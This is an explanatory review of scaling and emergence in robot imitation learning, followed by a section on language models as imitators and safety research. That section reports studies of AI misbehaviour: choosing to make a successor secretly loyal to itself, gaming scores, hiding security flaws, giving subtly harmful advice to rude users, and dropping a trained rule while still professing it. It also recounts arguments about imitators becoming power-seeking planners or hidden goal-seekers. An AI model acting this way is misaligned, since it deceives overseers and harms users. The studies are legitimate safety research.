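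Shi and colleagues' policies improved with more varied scenes but got worse when operators worked at different speeds. In chess, pooling many players cancelled out their scattered mistakes, but when one operator moves twice as fast as another, there may be no shared answer to recover. Shi and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they adjusted the recorded movements so that similar situations had similar speeds. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as it did with 2.5 times the pre-training data.

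In the nut task, the inexperienced pair's demonstrations also lasted 1.93 times as long on average as those of the experienced operators. With the 25-second limit, replacing experienced operators saves money only if the newcomers earn less than 1 / (1.55 × 1.93), or about a third, of the experienced hourly rate. Recordings that a team already has are still worth using, since adding inexperienced operators' demonstrations to an experienced set consistently raised success. These results come from four people and two tasks, and could easily differ with another four people.

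### When less data or more overfitting helps

A network overfits when its fit to the training examples keeps improving while its predictions on new ones get worse. Engineers usually stop training at that point, but robot researchers have often noticed that their policies do better if training continues. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) set out to reproduce this under controlled conditions. They wrote programs that move a simulated arm somewhat as people do, with smooth paths, varied speeds and grips, and occasional mistakes followed by recoveries. Unlike human operators, the programs can generate practically unlimited data.

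In two tasks, success generally held steady or kept rising long after the validation loss had begun to get worse. More surprisingly, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly but measurably better than policies trained on 50,000 in one task and 30,000 in another. The larger sets came from the same program with the same settings, and the researchers repeated the comparison with four independently generated datasets of each size. Networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal.

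Park and Levine offer a tentative explanation, which is plausible but untested. An overfitted policy may behave a little like a lookup system that finds the most similar recorded situation and follows that recording closely. The movement may not be ideal for the new situation, but it keeps the robot on a path that the data cover, which limits compounding error. A policy that generalises more smoothly could drift between recordings into positions that none of them contains.

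They also studied why policies that copy people need such large networks. For older simulated datasets, generated by simple scripts or by reinforcement learning, about half a million parameters are usually enough. With data from the human-like programs, success kept improving up to about 500 million parameters. The policies received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images, so the extra capacity was not needed for vision. Older scripts often push the controls to their limits or add random noise to a fixed plan. People approach the same block from different sides, at different speeds and with different grips, and their next movement depends on what they have just been doing. The network has to represent all these possibilities. The training method, a relative of diffusion, also explains part of the need for size. An alternative that builds movements from a fixed set of codes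 did better with small networks, though it too improved with size.

Other failures persisted even with unlimited data. Policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, while those that committed to 25 actions at a time (half a second of movement) did well. Giving a policy a record of recent positions lowered its prediction error but could also lower its success rate. One possible reason is causal confusion. In theory, unlimited data should cure this when the real cause is visible, so the result casts doubt on the idea that scale alone will fix it.

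All of these findings come from scripted data in simulation, and most rest on one or two tasks. The programs resemble people only in the ways that Park and Levine thought to include.

### An open recipe

Companies do much of the best work on large-scale behaviour cloning but rarely publish enough detail for others to repeat it. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* describes ABC, a project that released its whole system. The release includes 3,553 hours of demonstrations, covering 195 tasks on a two-armed robot station that costs about $8,000. It also includes training code, trained policies, a simulator with 400 hours of demonstrations and more than 100 hours of recorded real-world tests.

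The basic model is a diffusion policy with 2 billion parameters. It receives images from three cameras, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and it plans 30 movements at a time, or one second of action. The team developed it on a private collection of 7,000 hours, with 50 real trials per task. The best diffusion policy threw all the bottles into a bin in 74% of trials, loaded a dish rack in 23% and turned all the mugs the right way up in 2%. The team also tested a second kind of policy, built on a language model that can process images. With the same data, its average success over the three tasks ranged from 0% to 33%, depending on how the language model was connected to the part that generates movements.

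More pre-training data helped with delicate work. The team fine-tuned policies to take a credit card out of a wallet, sort LEGO bricks, cap a pen and unscrew a bottle. On all four tasks, policies with 3,500 hours of pre-training data beat those with none, and policies with 7,000 hours did better still.

Folding a cardboard box was harder, and the pre-trained policy never succeeded. Another 10 hours of demonstrations, in which operators followed a strict common procedure, brought performance to only 24%. The policy seemed to have learned the sequence of steps but couldn't make the small corrections between them. The team therefore used a version of DAgger, in which operators took over whenever the robot struggled and finished the task. Each round added only 1 to 1.5 hours of recordings, and the researchers call this data crucial to the robot's eventual success.

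ABC also tested which measurements, taken without running a robot, predict real performance. Validation loss did not, but the distance between the policy's finished actions and the human's did, as did the loss on the training data. This fits Park and Levine's finding that overfitting can be harmless. Progress in simulation also predicted real progress, with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 saved versions of the policies. EgoScale's formula and several of the other curves describe some form of validation loss, so how well they forecast robot performance depends on the training method.

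### How much evidence the laws rest on

| Study | What varied | Tasks | Points on the curve | Tests per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Objects and places | 2 | 6 | 40 real trials per task |
| Shi and colleagues | Pre-training demonstrations | 4 | 4 | 120 real trials |
| Zheng, Niu and colleagues | Hours of human video | 5 | 5 | About 100 real trials |
| Xiang and colleagues | Hours of human video | 3 | 3 | 60 real trials |
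| Xu and colleagues | Clearance and demonstrations | 3 | 5 or 6 clearances | 300 simulated trials per policy |

These are small numbers on which to base a scaling law. Lin and colleagues left the floor out of their formula because six points were too few to justify fitting a third parameter. In NVIDIA's driving experiment, the floor made up most of the error, so a robot curve without one could be far too optimistic at larger scales. The points are also less certain than they look on a graph, since most come from one or two training runs.

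Each row describes the robots, tasks and scoring of a single project. Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues are both based mainly at Tsinghua University, and Shi and colleagues include staff of AgiBot, which makes the robot they used. *Teach and Grow* (2026) cites a broad meta-analysis that found power-law-like improvement across many robot-learning studies, so the general trend is better supported than any single curve. The rates vary widely. Halving a robot's shortfall takes from 2.3 to 5,800 times as much data, depending on the task and on whether researchers count places, objects or recordings. The ABC team, which has one of the largest open datasets in the field, lists how behaviour cloning scales with data and model size as an open question.

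## Do new abilities appear as the data grows?

Most of the curves so far show machines getting gradually better at tasks that people demonstrated. Many developers also claim that, with enough data, a robot or a car starts to do things that it could not do before and that nobody taught it. They usually call this emergence, a word that covers three different claims. The first is that success at a task stays near zero as the data grows and then jumps. The second is that the machine succeeds at a task that no demonstration showed. The third, recombination, is that the machine joins skills from separate demonstrations to do a job that none of them contains.

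Sudden improvement, success at undemonstrated tasks and recombination can each occur without the others. A robot trained on thousands of demonstrations of one task may improve at it suddenly, while success at undemonstrated tasks may rise slowly and steadily. For undemonstrated tasks and recombination, it also matters whether anyone checked the training data for the supposedly new ability, and whether the ability could have come from a language or vision model. Most large robot policies start from a network already trained on billions of words and images, so a robot's ability to recognise a dinosaur may not come from its demonstrations at all.

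### Jumps and how they are scored

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was arithmetic, where accuracy stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

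In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. When they gave credit for getting closer to the right answer, the sudden rise in arithmetic scores became gradual.

The same thing happens with robots. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is p¹⁰.

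| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 of 10 | 3% |
| 90% | 5.9 of 10 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.5 of 10 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the success rate at each step rises by less than a third, but the success rate for the whole task rises twelvefold. That jump matters to anyone who wants to use the robot, since one that finishes the task 3% of the time is useless. But a developer who had measured success at each step could have predicted the jump.

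The scoring method does not explain every jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, language models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain level, even with graded scores. Each claimed jump therefore has to be checked separately, preferably with a score that gives partial credit.

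### Fruit and crumpled clothes

*GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this arithmetic well. The policy, from the robotics company GigaAI, learned from about 37,000 hours of robot, human and simulated recordings. The researchers also trained the same design on progressively larger parts of the robot data and tested it on handling fruit and on folding clothes from a crumpled heap. Fruit handling improved fairly smoothly, but clothes folding depended much more sharply on the amount of data. The researchers regard this sharper dependence as a direct sign of emergence.

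If there is instead no jump, and each tenfold increase in data halves the failure rate at every step, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, then success at a one-step task rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%. Success at a ten-step task rises from 1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The short task improves most at the beginning and the long one later, although the robot learns every step at the same rate. The paper mainly measures the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task, and folding a crumpled shirt takes many more steps than picking up fruit.

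One would expect this contrast even if none of the underlying skills improved suddenly. A sudden improvement could still have occurred, because folding may depend on a skill, such as finding a corner in crumpled cloth, that appears abruptly. Measuring the success rate for each step at each amount of data would distinguish between the two explanations.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of score matters. Ye and colleagues gave the policy an extra predicted image of the scene a moment later and an estimate of whether the task was progressing, both from a separate world model. They compared four versions of the policy on a gift-wrapping task.

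| Extra inputs | Average score with partial credit | Gifts wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 0% |
| Predicted image | 71.4% | 20% |
| Progress estimate | 93.3% | 60% |
| Both | 96.7% | 80% |

The first version finished no gifts, so it had no ability by that measure, but it already earned most of the points. In clothes folding, all four versions succeeded every time, so the success rate did not show that the average score rose from 68.3% to 88.3% and the average time fell from 107 to 75 seconds.

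An ability can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. When the researchers compared three ways of connecting the vision-language model to the part of the network that generates movements, one design folded shirts in 30% of trials and the other two never did. They also typically ran only 10 to 20 trials per test, so a score of zero may be partly bad luck.

Generalist, an American robotics company, claimed a different kind of threshold when it announced its GEN-0 models in November 2025, which it had trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings. It reported that models with about 1 billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving, and called this a phase transition. Its evidence was the error in predicting actions, which is a graded measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the threshold. But small networks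 also levelled off in the Atari and NetHack experiments, simply because they were too small for the data. GEN-0's threshold can help an engineer choose a model size, but it doesn't identify a task that robots could suddenly do.

### When human video starts to help

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper from the American company Physical Intelligence, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) studied when a robot can learn something from watching people that no robot has shown it. They filmed 14 hours of people doing four tasks, with cameras on the head and wrists, and estimated the hand movements. They then fine-tuned one version of the company's π0.5 policy on robot demonstrations of similar tasks alone, and another on an equal mix of robot demonstrations and human video.

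| Test | What only the human video showed | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | This kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | This home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | These objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg test is the clearest example. The robot demonstrations included putting eggs into cartons but never sorting them. Without the human video, the policy put eggs into the two cartons more or less at random, so it scored not far above 50%.

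To find out what made this possible, the researchers repeated the comparison with more and less varied robot pre-training. They used none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the combinations of scene and task in their data for the robots being tested, and then added data from other kinds of robot. The human video did not help with none or 25%, but it clearly helped with 75% or more, and it helped most when pre-training included the other robots. On the egg task, more robot pre-training made the policy better able to learn sorting from people, but did not teach it to sort by itself.

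All-or-nothing scoring is a poor explanation for the apparent threshold, because the egg and table tests counted each object separately. But the evidence for a sharp threshold is thin, because there were only six levels of pre-training and the benefit at each level is the difference between two uncertain scores. When Kareer and colleagues plotted the policy's internal activity, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters without pre-training and overlapped more as variety increased. That looks like a gradual change whose practical benefit becomes visible only after a while. The amount of data presumably grew with its variety, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

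The experiment answers the question about earlier models unusually well, because the run with no robot pre-training started from the vision-language model alone and human video did not improve it. That model therefore could not have produced the transfer by itself, though it may still be necessary, since every other run started from it too. In the egg and table tests, the policy also worked without a separate component that plans in words, so the human video must have influenced its movements directly.

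Sorting eggs was new to the robot, but the training data included video of people doing it. The new ability is therefore learning a task from human video and performing it with a robot body. This ability may also depend on how the system is trained. EgoScale, which trained on human video before any robot data, found steady gains as the data grew, with no threshold.

### Tasks without robot demonstrations

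*Open-HumanWAM* makes some of the boldest recent claims and reports two studies that are best considered separately. In the first, researchers trained policies on 100 to 50,000 hours of egocentric video and then on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. With the better-performing of two designs, increasing the video from the smallest to the largest amount raised the success rate from 49.1% to 73.2% in scenes with new backgrounds and tabletops. When lighting, clutter and table height also changed, the rate rose from 21.5% to 42.9%. Each tenfold increase in video added roughly 8 or 9 percentage points, with no sudden jump. The overall trend was predictable, though averaging over 50 tasks could hide jumps in individual tasks that occurred at different amounts of video. Because the policies were trained on robot demonstrations of every task, the study shows that more video made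 them more robust to changes in the scene, but not whether it helped them perform new tasks.

The second study tested zero-shot performance. The researchers trained three versions of a larger policy on 14,618 hours of robot data plus zero, 15,901 or 45,938 hours of human video. Each version then attempted 20 tasks ten times each on a real robot, without further training. Average success rose from 20.0% with no human video to 26.0% with the smaller amount and 30.5% with the larger. A fourth version used the largest dataset but drew half of every training batch from robot data, up from about a quarter.

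| Task | Robot data only | + 15,901 h of human video | + 45,938 h | + 45,938 h, half robot data per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 0% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Stack two bowls | 0% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Lift one bottle with each hand | 0% | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Grasp and lift a block | 80% | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 20.0% | 26.0% | 30.5% | 29.0% |

The improvement in the average, from 40 successes in 200 attempts to 61, is fairly solid. The pretrained models can't explain it, because every version started from the same ones. The claim that human video produced entirely new abilities, such as stacking blocks, is weaker. Block stacking rose from no successes in ten attempts to three. If two equally good policies had three successes between them, all three would go to the second about one time in ten by luck, so some such cases are to be expected among 20 tasks.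 Bowl stacking appeared with some human video and disappeared with more. It then reached six successes in ten attempts with a different mix of the same data, so a lack of data doesn't explain its absence from the third version.

The number of tasks with at least one success, another all-or-nothing score, rose from 10 to 14 and then 16. Raising a robot's success rate on a task from 5% to 10% raises its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts from 40% to 65%. A general improvement would therefore add tasks to the count even if the robot had gained no new abilities.

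The lack of target-task demonstrations is also weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems. The robot recordings carry 751 distinct task labels, of which 130 contain the word "place", 40 "cup" and 37 "plate". Placing a cup on a coaster is similar to these tasks, and the tens of thousands of hours of people working with their hands probably include many people putting down cups. Transfer to a new robot could be tested more strictly. In a simulated version of the test, the policy controlled a type of robot that was absent from its training, and average success over 50 tasks was 13.94%, up from 11.48% without human video. The policy did transfer to a new body, but its success rate was low.

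The policy's other claimed ability is in-context learning, which means adapting to information supplied at the time of use, without changing the network's parameters. Here, that information is a picture of the desired result. From the same starting scene, one picture led the robot to put a bottle on the table in front of a green block, and another led it to put the bottle on top of a purple one. After further training on particular tasks, it could also follow pictures that showed human hands. The researchers call this ability emergent, but the policy had been trained to follow goal pictures, since 80% of its training examples included, as the goal, an image from later in the same recording. The evidence is also a set of example runs rather than a success rate.

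### Recombined skills and borrowed knowledge

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) is the classic example of a robot model using knowledge from the web. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it reached for a toy dinosaur, although no robot demonstration had mentioned extinction. RT-2 was a vision-language model trained on web data and then on robot data. Its developers said that the web data had not given the robot new movements. The model had learned to grasp toys from the robot data, and the web data let it work out which toy the words meant.

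*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, makes a stronger claim. Its policy folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had no laundry examples in the training data, though other robots did. It matched experienced operators who were folding a shirt with that robot by remote control for the first time, which is a modest baseline. But the robot's arms were much longer and heavier than most in the data and needed a different way of handling the shirt.

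The policy also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task meant to require a new combination of skills, while a person coached it through each step with live instructions. Carrying out each step with an unfamiliar appliance is an achievement, but the person had already worked out which steps to combine. The researchers can then use the coaching records to train a planner to give the instructions, but by then a person has demonstrated the combination.

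Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is so broad that it is hard to quantify how new a test instruction is. Anyone who trains on large, mixed collections has this problem, and it gets worse as the collections grow. One response is to build tests that contradict the data. In the company's recordings, rubbish goes into the bin and dishes go into a tub, so the researchers asked the robot to do the reverse. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when they had recorded only the opposite. The new policy did much better than its two predecessors. These are among the best tests of recombination available, because a policy that repeated familiar sequences would fail them. However, the policy may still have seen similar tasks, since its training data also included public robot datasets and human video that the company had not recorded itself.

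Earlier models clearly contributed to the policy's abilities. The policy starts from Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. A separate image generator, pretrained on web data, can draw the scene that the robot should produce next. On unusual requests, such as picking up something to eat soup with, these pictures raised success further, which the researchers attribute to knowledge from the image generator. The training data also included recordings of earlier robots that had improved through reinforcement learning, so the policy did not learn only by imitating people. Versions trained without these recordings did worse on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry.

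Theory gives some idea of how new an imitator's behaviour can be. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, analyses policies that first predict a future scene and then choose an action to match it, as Open-HumanWAM's first policies do in their stronger design. One might hope that a machine that imagines the future could go beyond its demonstrators. Let h be the situation, y a possible future and a an action. Averaged over the futures it imagines, an ideal policy of this kind takes action a with probability

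Σ p(y | h) · p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

The right-hand side is how often the demonstrators took that action in that situation, which is also what ideal behaviour cloning would learn. Predicting the future may speed up learning, but it does not change the policy to be learned.

The result assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a policy that samples from what it has learned. The chess models that beat their sources did not meet the last condition, because they always preferred the likeliest move. More importantly, the equation applies only to situations that occur in the demonstrations. What a policy does when it first encounters an air fryer depends on how the network generalises. Yu also shows that recordings may not be enough to determine what an untried action would do. He constructs a problem with two actions in which every learner limited to recordings does badly in some version, while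 a single informative trial is enough to choose correctly. So an imitator may well recombine what people did, but discovering that something nobody tried works better generally takes additional assumptions or trials.

### Tesla's "natural emergent properties"

Tesla also claims emergent abilities in its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its application for European approval of FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. Tesla describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". The company calls collision avoidance, anticipation, safe distances and obedience to traffic rules "natural emergent properties" of this learning.

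None of the three claims fits that statement well. Tesla offers no curve showing that these behaviours are absent with little data and appear with more. The behaviours are also present in the training data, since keeping a safe distance is part of the good driving that the network learned to copy. Tesla says its extensive training data includes critical situations that most drivers never meet. A network that avoids a collision after seeing many avoided collisions has learned what its examples showed. "Emergent" here seems to mean that no engineer wrote a rule for the behaviour. That is true of everything a neural network learns from examples, and it is not evidence that the behaviour is reliable.

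The abilities that emerge in this sense also depend on what the drivers did. The same application includes a request for the system to be allowed to exceed the detected speed limit, in certain cases, to keep up with surrounding traffic. In a sample of 708 European cases where the system exceeded the detected limit, it drove at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases. This is how a good copy of human drivers would behave. It may be sensible driving, and the detected limit may sometimes be wrong, but it is in some tension with the claim that obeying traffic rules emerges by itself.

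Removing a safe behaviour from the training data and checking whether the car still shows it would test the stronger claim directly. Li Auto's researchers did this on a small scale by leaving out examples of steering around obstacles at highway speed, but they tested only predicted paths. Tesla relies mainly on collision rates and other records of the system in use, and credits the low collision rates partly to the drivers who supervise the car.

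## Language models as imitators of human writing, and the argument over safety

A language model starts out as a behaviour-cloned policy. In pretraining, the stage that uses most of the data, it learns to predict the next word of books, web pages and forum posts. With the text so far as the observation and the next word as the action, the behaviour-cloning objective is to maximise

Σ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, θ)

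where xₜ is word number t (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word).

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, treat everything that a page leaves out about its writer's circumstances and intentions as a hidden variable z, which the model can only infer from the text so far:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, z) · P(z | text), summed over z

The ideal imitator is therefore a mixture of everyone who might have written the page. Suppose that on 60% of the pages about whether reading in dim light ruins your eyes, the writer wrongly says that it does. A model that always picks the most likely answer is then wrong every time, like the driving policy that copies a speeding majority.

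Most people never use a model that has only been pretrained. Developers train it further, first to imitate sample conversations with a helpful assistant and then using feedback about its own answers, which is no longer imitation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining produces a model that can continue a text in the manner of many real and fictional people, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why Anthropic's assistant, Claude, wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, and why a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

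This account would also explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code start to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Someone who hides flaws in another person's code is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether a model could have goals of its own, separate from those of the character it plays.

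### Misconceptions and scale

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested how copying web text affects accuracy. It used 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers say this is expected if models learn false answers from their training text, because larger models are better at predicting that text, including its misconceptions.

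This is a clear example of scale strengthening an inherited fault, but the models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and the researchers chose questions that tend to bring out the fault. They also suggested that training on something other than web text was a more promising remedy than scale, and developers now do this routinely. A truthful answer from a current assistant is therefore weak evidence of what imitation alone would have produced. More recent experiments change the training text, keep the rest of the training the same or nearly the same, and measure how the model behaves.

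### Changing the text and measuring behaviour

Human writing about AI includes many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn such behaviour from text about it. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary text, and the second from text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

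Each model then faced 4,174 scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option.

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
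| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would choose the bad option half the time, so the models trained on ordinary text and on stories of bad behaviour were not far from guessing. The results are much stronger evidence that text can teach good choices than that ordinary writing teaches bad ones. All four models were then given the same further training on conversations and preferences. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly in 9% of the covered scenarios, and the one trained on ordinary text in 34%. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, which counts against the idea that models simply behave as their training text describes.

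Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added examples of an assistant's judgement instead of stories about AI. In about a tenth of the documents, they inserted a short comment in which an assistant assessed the text against a written list of values. They then tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments had not addressed. A model with 3 billion parameters that saw these comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a plain model. With 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text, the reduction was only about 2 points. This fits the pattern in TruthfulQA, where larger models more strongly reflected whatever the text taught, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

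The two studies' results on timing conflict. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. The model then made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added ten times as many documents throughout. Minder and colleagues found that adding comments only near the end did not improve results on the moral dilemmas, though it did help the model refuse harmful requests. The reason for the difference is unclear because the studies used different documents, tests and model sizes. Both studies also scored choices between fixed options, which is an easier test of honesty than a task that rewards lying.

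Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly such lessons hold. In their invented shipping office, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter's choice of crew was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, trained on documents about cost-cutting dispatchers, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

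The researchers then replaced 164 of the sample decisions, or 2%, with ones that put cost above the charter. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still recited and endorsed the charter when asked about it, so a developer who had only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect when every sample decision followed the charter. For two rules that never came up in those decisions, compliance was 53%, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter documents. Compliance fell when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules with general descriptions, which is perhaps what one should expect from a model that learns by imitation.

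*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on documents that presented gaming a score as compatible with good behaviour. The aim was to keep the model from misbehaving in other ways if it later learned to game scores, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

Reinforcement learning may weaken the influence of text further. Baines and colleagues found that, in a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned from sample decisions, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. They describe earlier findings as mixed. Researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of such text can survive reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that these effects tend to disappear when a model learns to reason. Neither Tice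 and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues tested whether the effects survive reinforcement learning.

### The case for imitation as a safety strategy

Some researchers argue that a machine trained only to copy people would be safe even if it were very capable. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let humanity die out. A machine that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a human. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts such an outcome.

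Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns only extinction, so it doesn't rule out fraud, bullying or the other harms that people do to one another. It also excludes reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous. Current assistants are trained by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly cover them.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer a formal guarantee for a cautious imitator that can ask its demonstrator to take over. At each step, the imitator:

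1. weighs many candidate models of the demonstrator by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's actions so far
2. keeps those whose weight passes a threshold set by a number α
3. gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it
4. uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose two models remain. One gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.3. If any remaining model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it unaided. This resembles the policy that stops when its validators disagree, except that the demonstrator takes over instead. Unlike most imitation theory, the proof doesn't require the world to reset after a mistake.

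The researchers tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

If the imitator initially gives weight w to the true model of the demonstrator, that model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it stays, events that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. Requests for help become rarer over time.

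These bounds are very loose, and the travel agent did far better than they guarantee. Even with only two possible actions and the most favourable values of α and w, the bound on unlikely events over 1,000 steps is uninformative unless the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

The guarantee also requires that the candidates include an exact model of the demonstrator, that α be well below w (which nobody knows in advance), and that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first assumption is unrealistic in many settings, though they think the result may survive a good approximation. The demonstrator also has to be available to answer queries. A model pretrained on the web can't meet this requirement, because its demonstrator is everyone who has posted there and the model can't query them.

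### Does good prediction require a planner?

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that successful imitation might produce a dangerous system. People plan, so a flexible network that predicts their decisions well should learn something like their planning process. But it will probably not learn that process exactly. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead and settle for a good enough result, while the network learns to plan without either limit. Such a planner could seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

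Krueger raises three doubts about his own argument. The person may have had information that the network lacks, in which case the learned process may look quite different. The errors may be harmless. Developers might be able to choose networks that can't represent planners. He says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a network has to fit all its training data, and no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world as a precaution. A network that predicted such behaviour would make obvious errors. Training would correct them, because it should find a slightly different network if that network would fit the data better.

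I think the disagreement comes down to whether the data include situations in which a human planner and an unlimited one would act differently.

The two often make the same choice in everyday decisions, so those decisions don't distinguish them. The shipping office example supports both sides on a small scale. Thousands of sample decisions were consistent with two motives, and the model's earlier training determined which one it followed, as Krueger might fear. But 164 decisions that separated the motives were enough to change the model's behaviour, which supports Cohen and Hutter wherever such examples exist. No human recording shows what a person would do with the chance to take over the world, so in that case the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

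A related argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that excellent prediction requires deciding what to pay attention to. A part of the network that made those decisions well would be pursuing the goal of accurate prediction, and might seize resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would only have evidence of its choices affecting the calculation it belongs to. The simplest account of its effects would therefore leave out the outside world, so the part would have no reason to try to influence that world.

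In another version, a hidden goal-seeker imitates people perfectly during training and acts on its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that the goal-seeker's only useful contribution during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the goal-seeker. They admit that this reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive. Both sides rely on reasoning about networks that nobody has examined, not on experiments.

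### Copying people who lie

People deceive one another and protect themselves, so a language model that accurately imitates human writing may do the same. Bengio and colleagues (2025) include this concern in their case for "Scientist AI", the alternative to AI agents they propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides direct evidence that assistants can pick up such behaviour from stories about people. Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories without any AI characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person is insulted and then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained assistant then talked with another AI posing as a user who wanted everyday advice. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it partway through, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless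 stories alone, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%.

In further tests, the assistant picked up the habits of helpful characters more often than those of dismissive ones. It also picked up the habits of characters from elite universities more often than those of otherwise identical characters from less prestigious ones. A villain in a novel may therefore have less influence than a kind, competent character who takes revenge. The stories were machine-written and added in small, concentrated sets after the model's main training, so the 16% figure does not estimate the effect of ordinary fiction.

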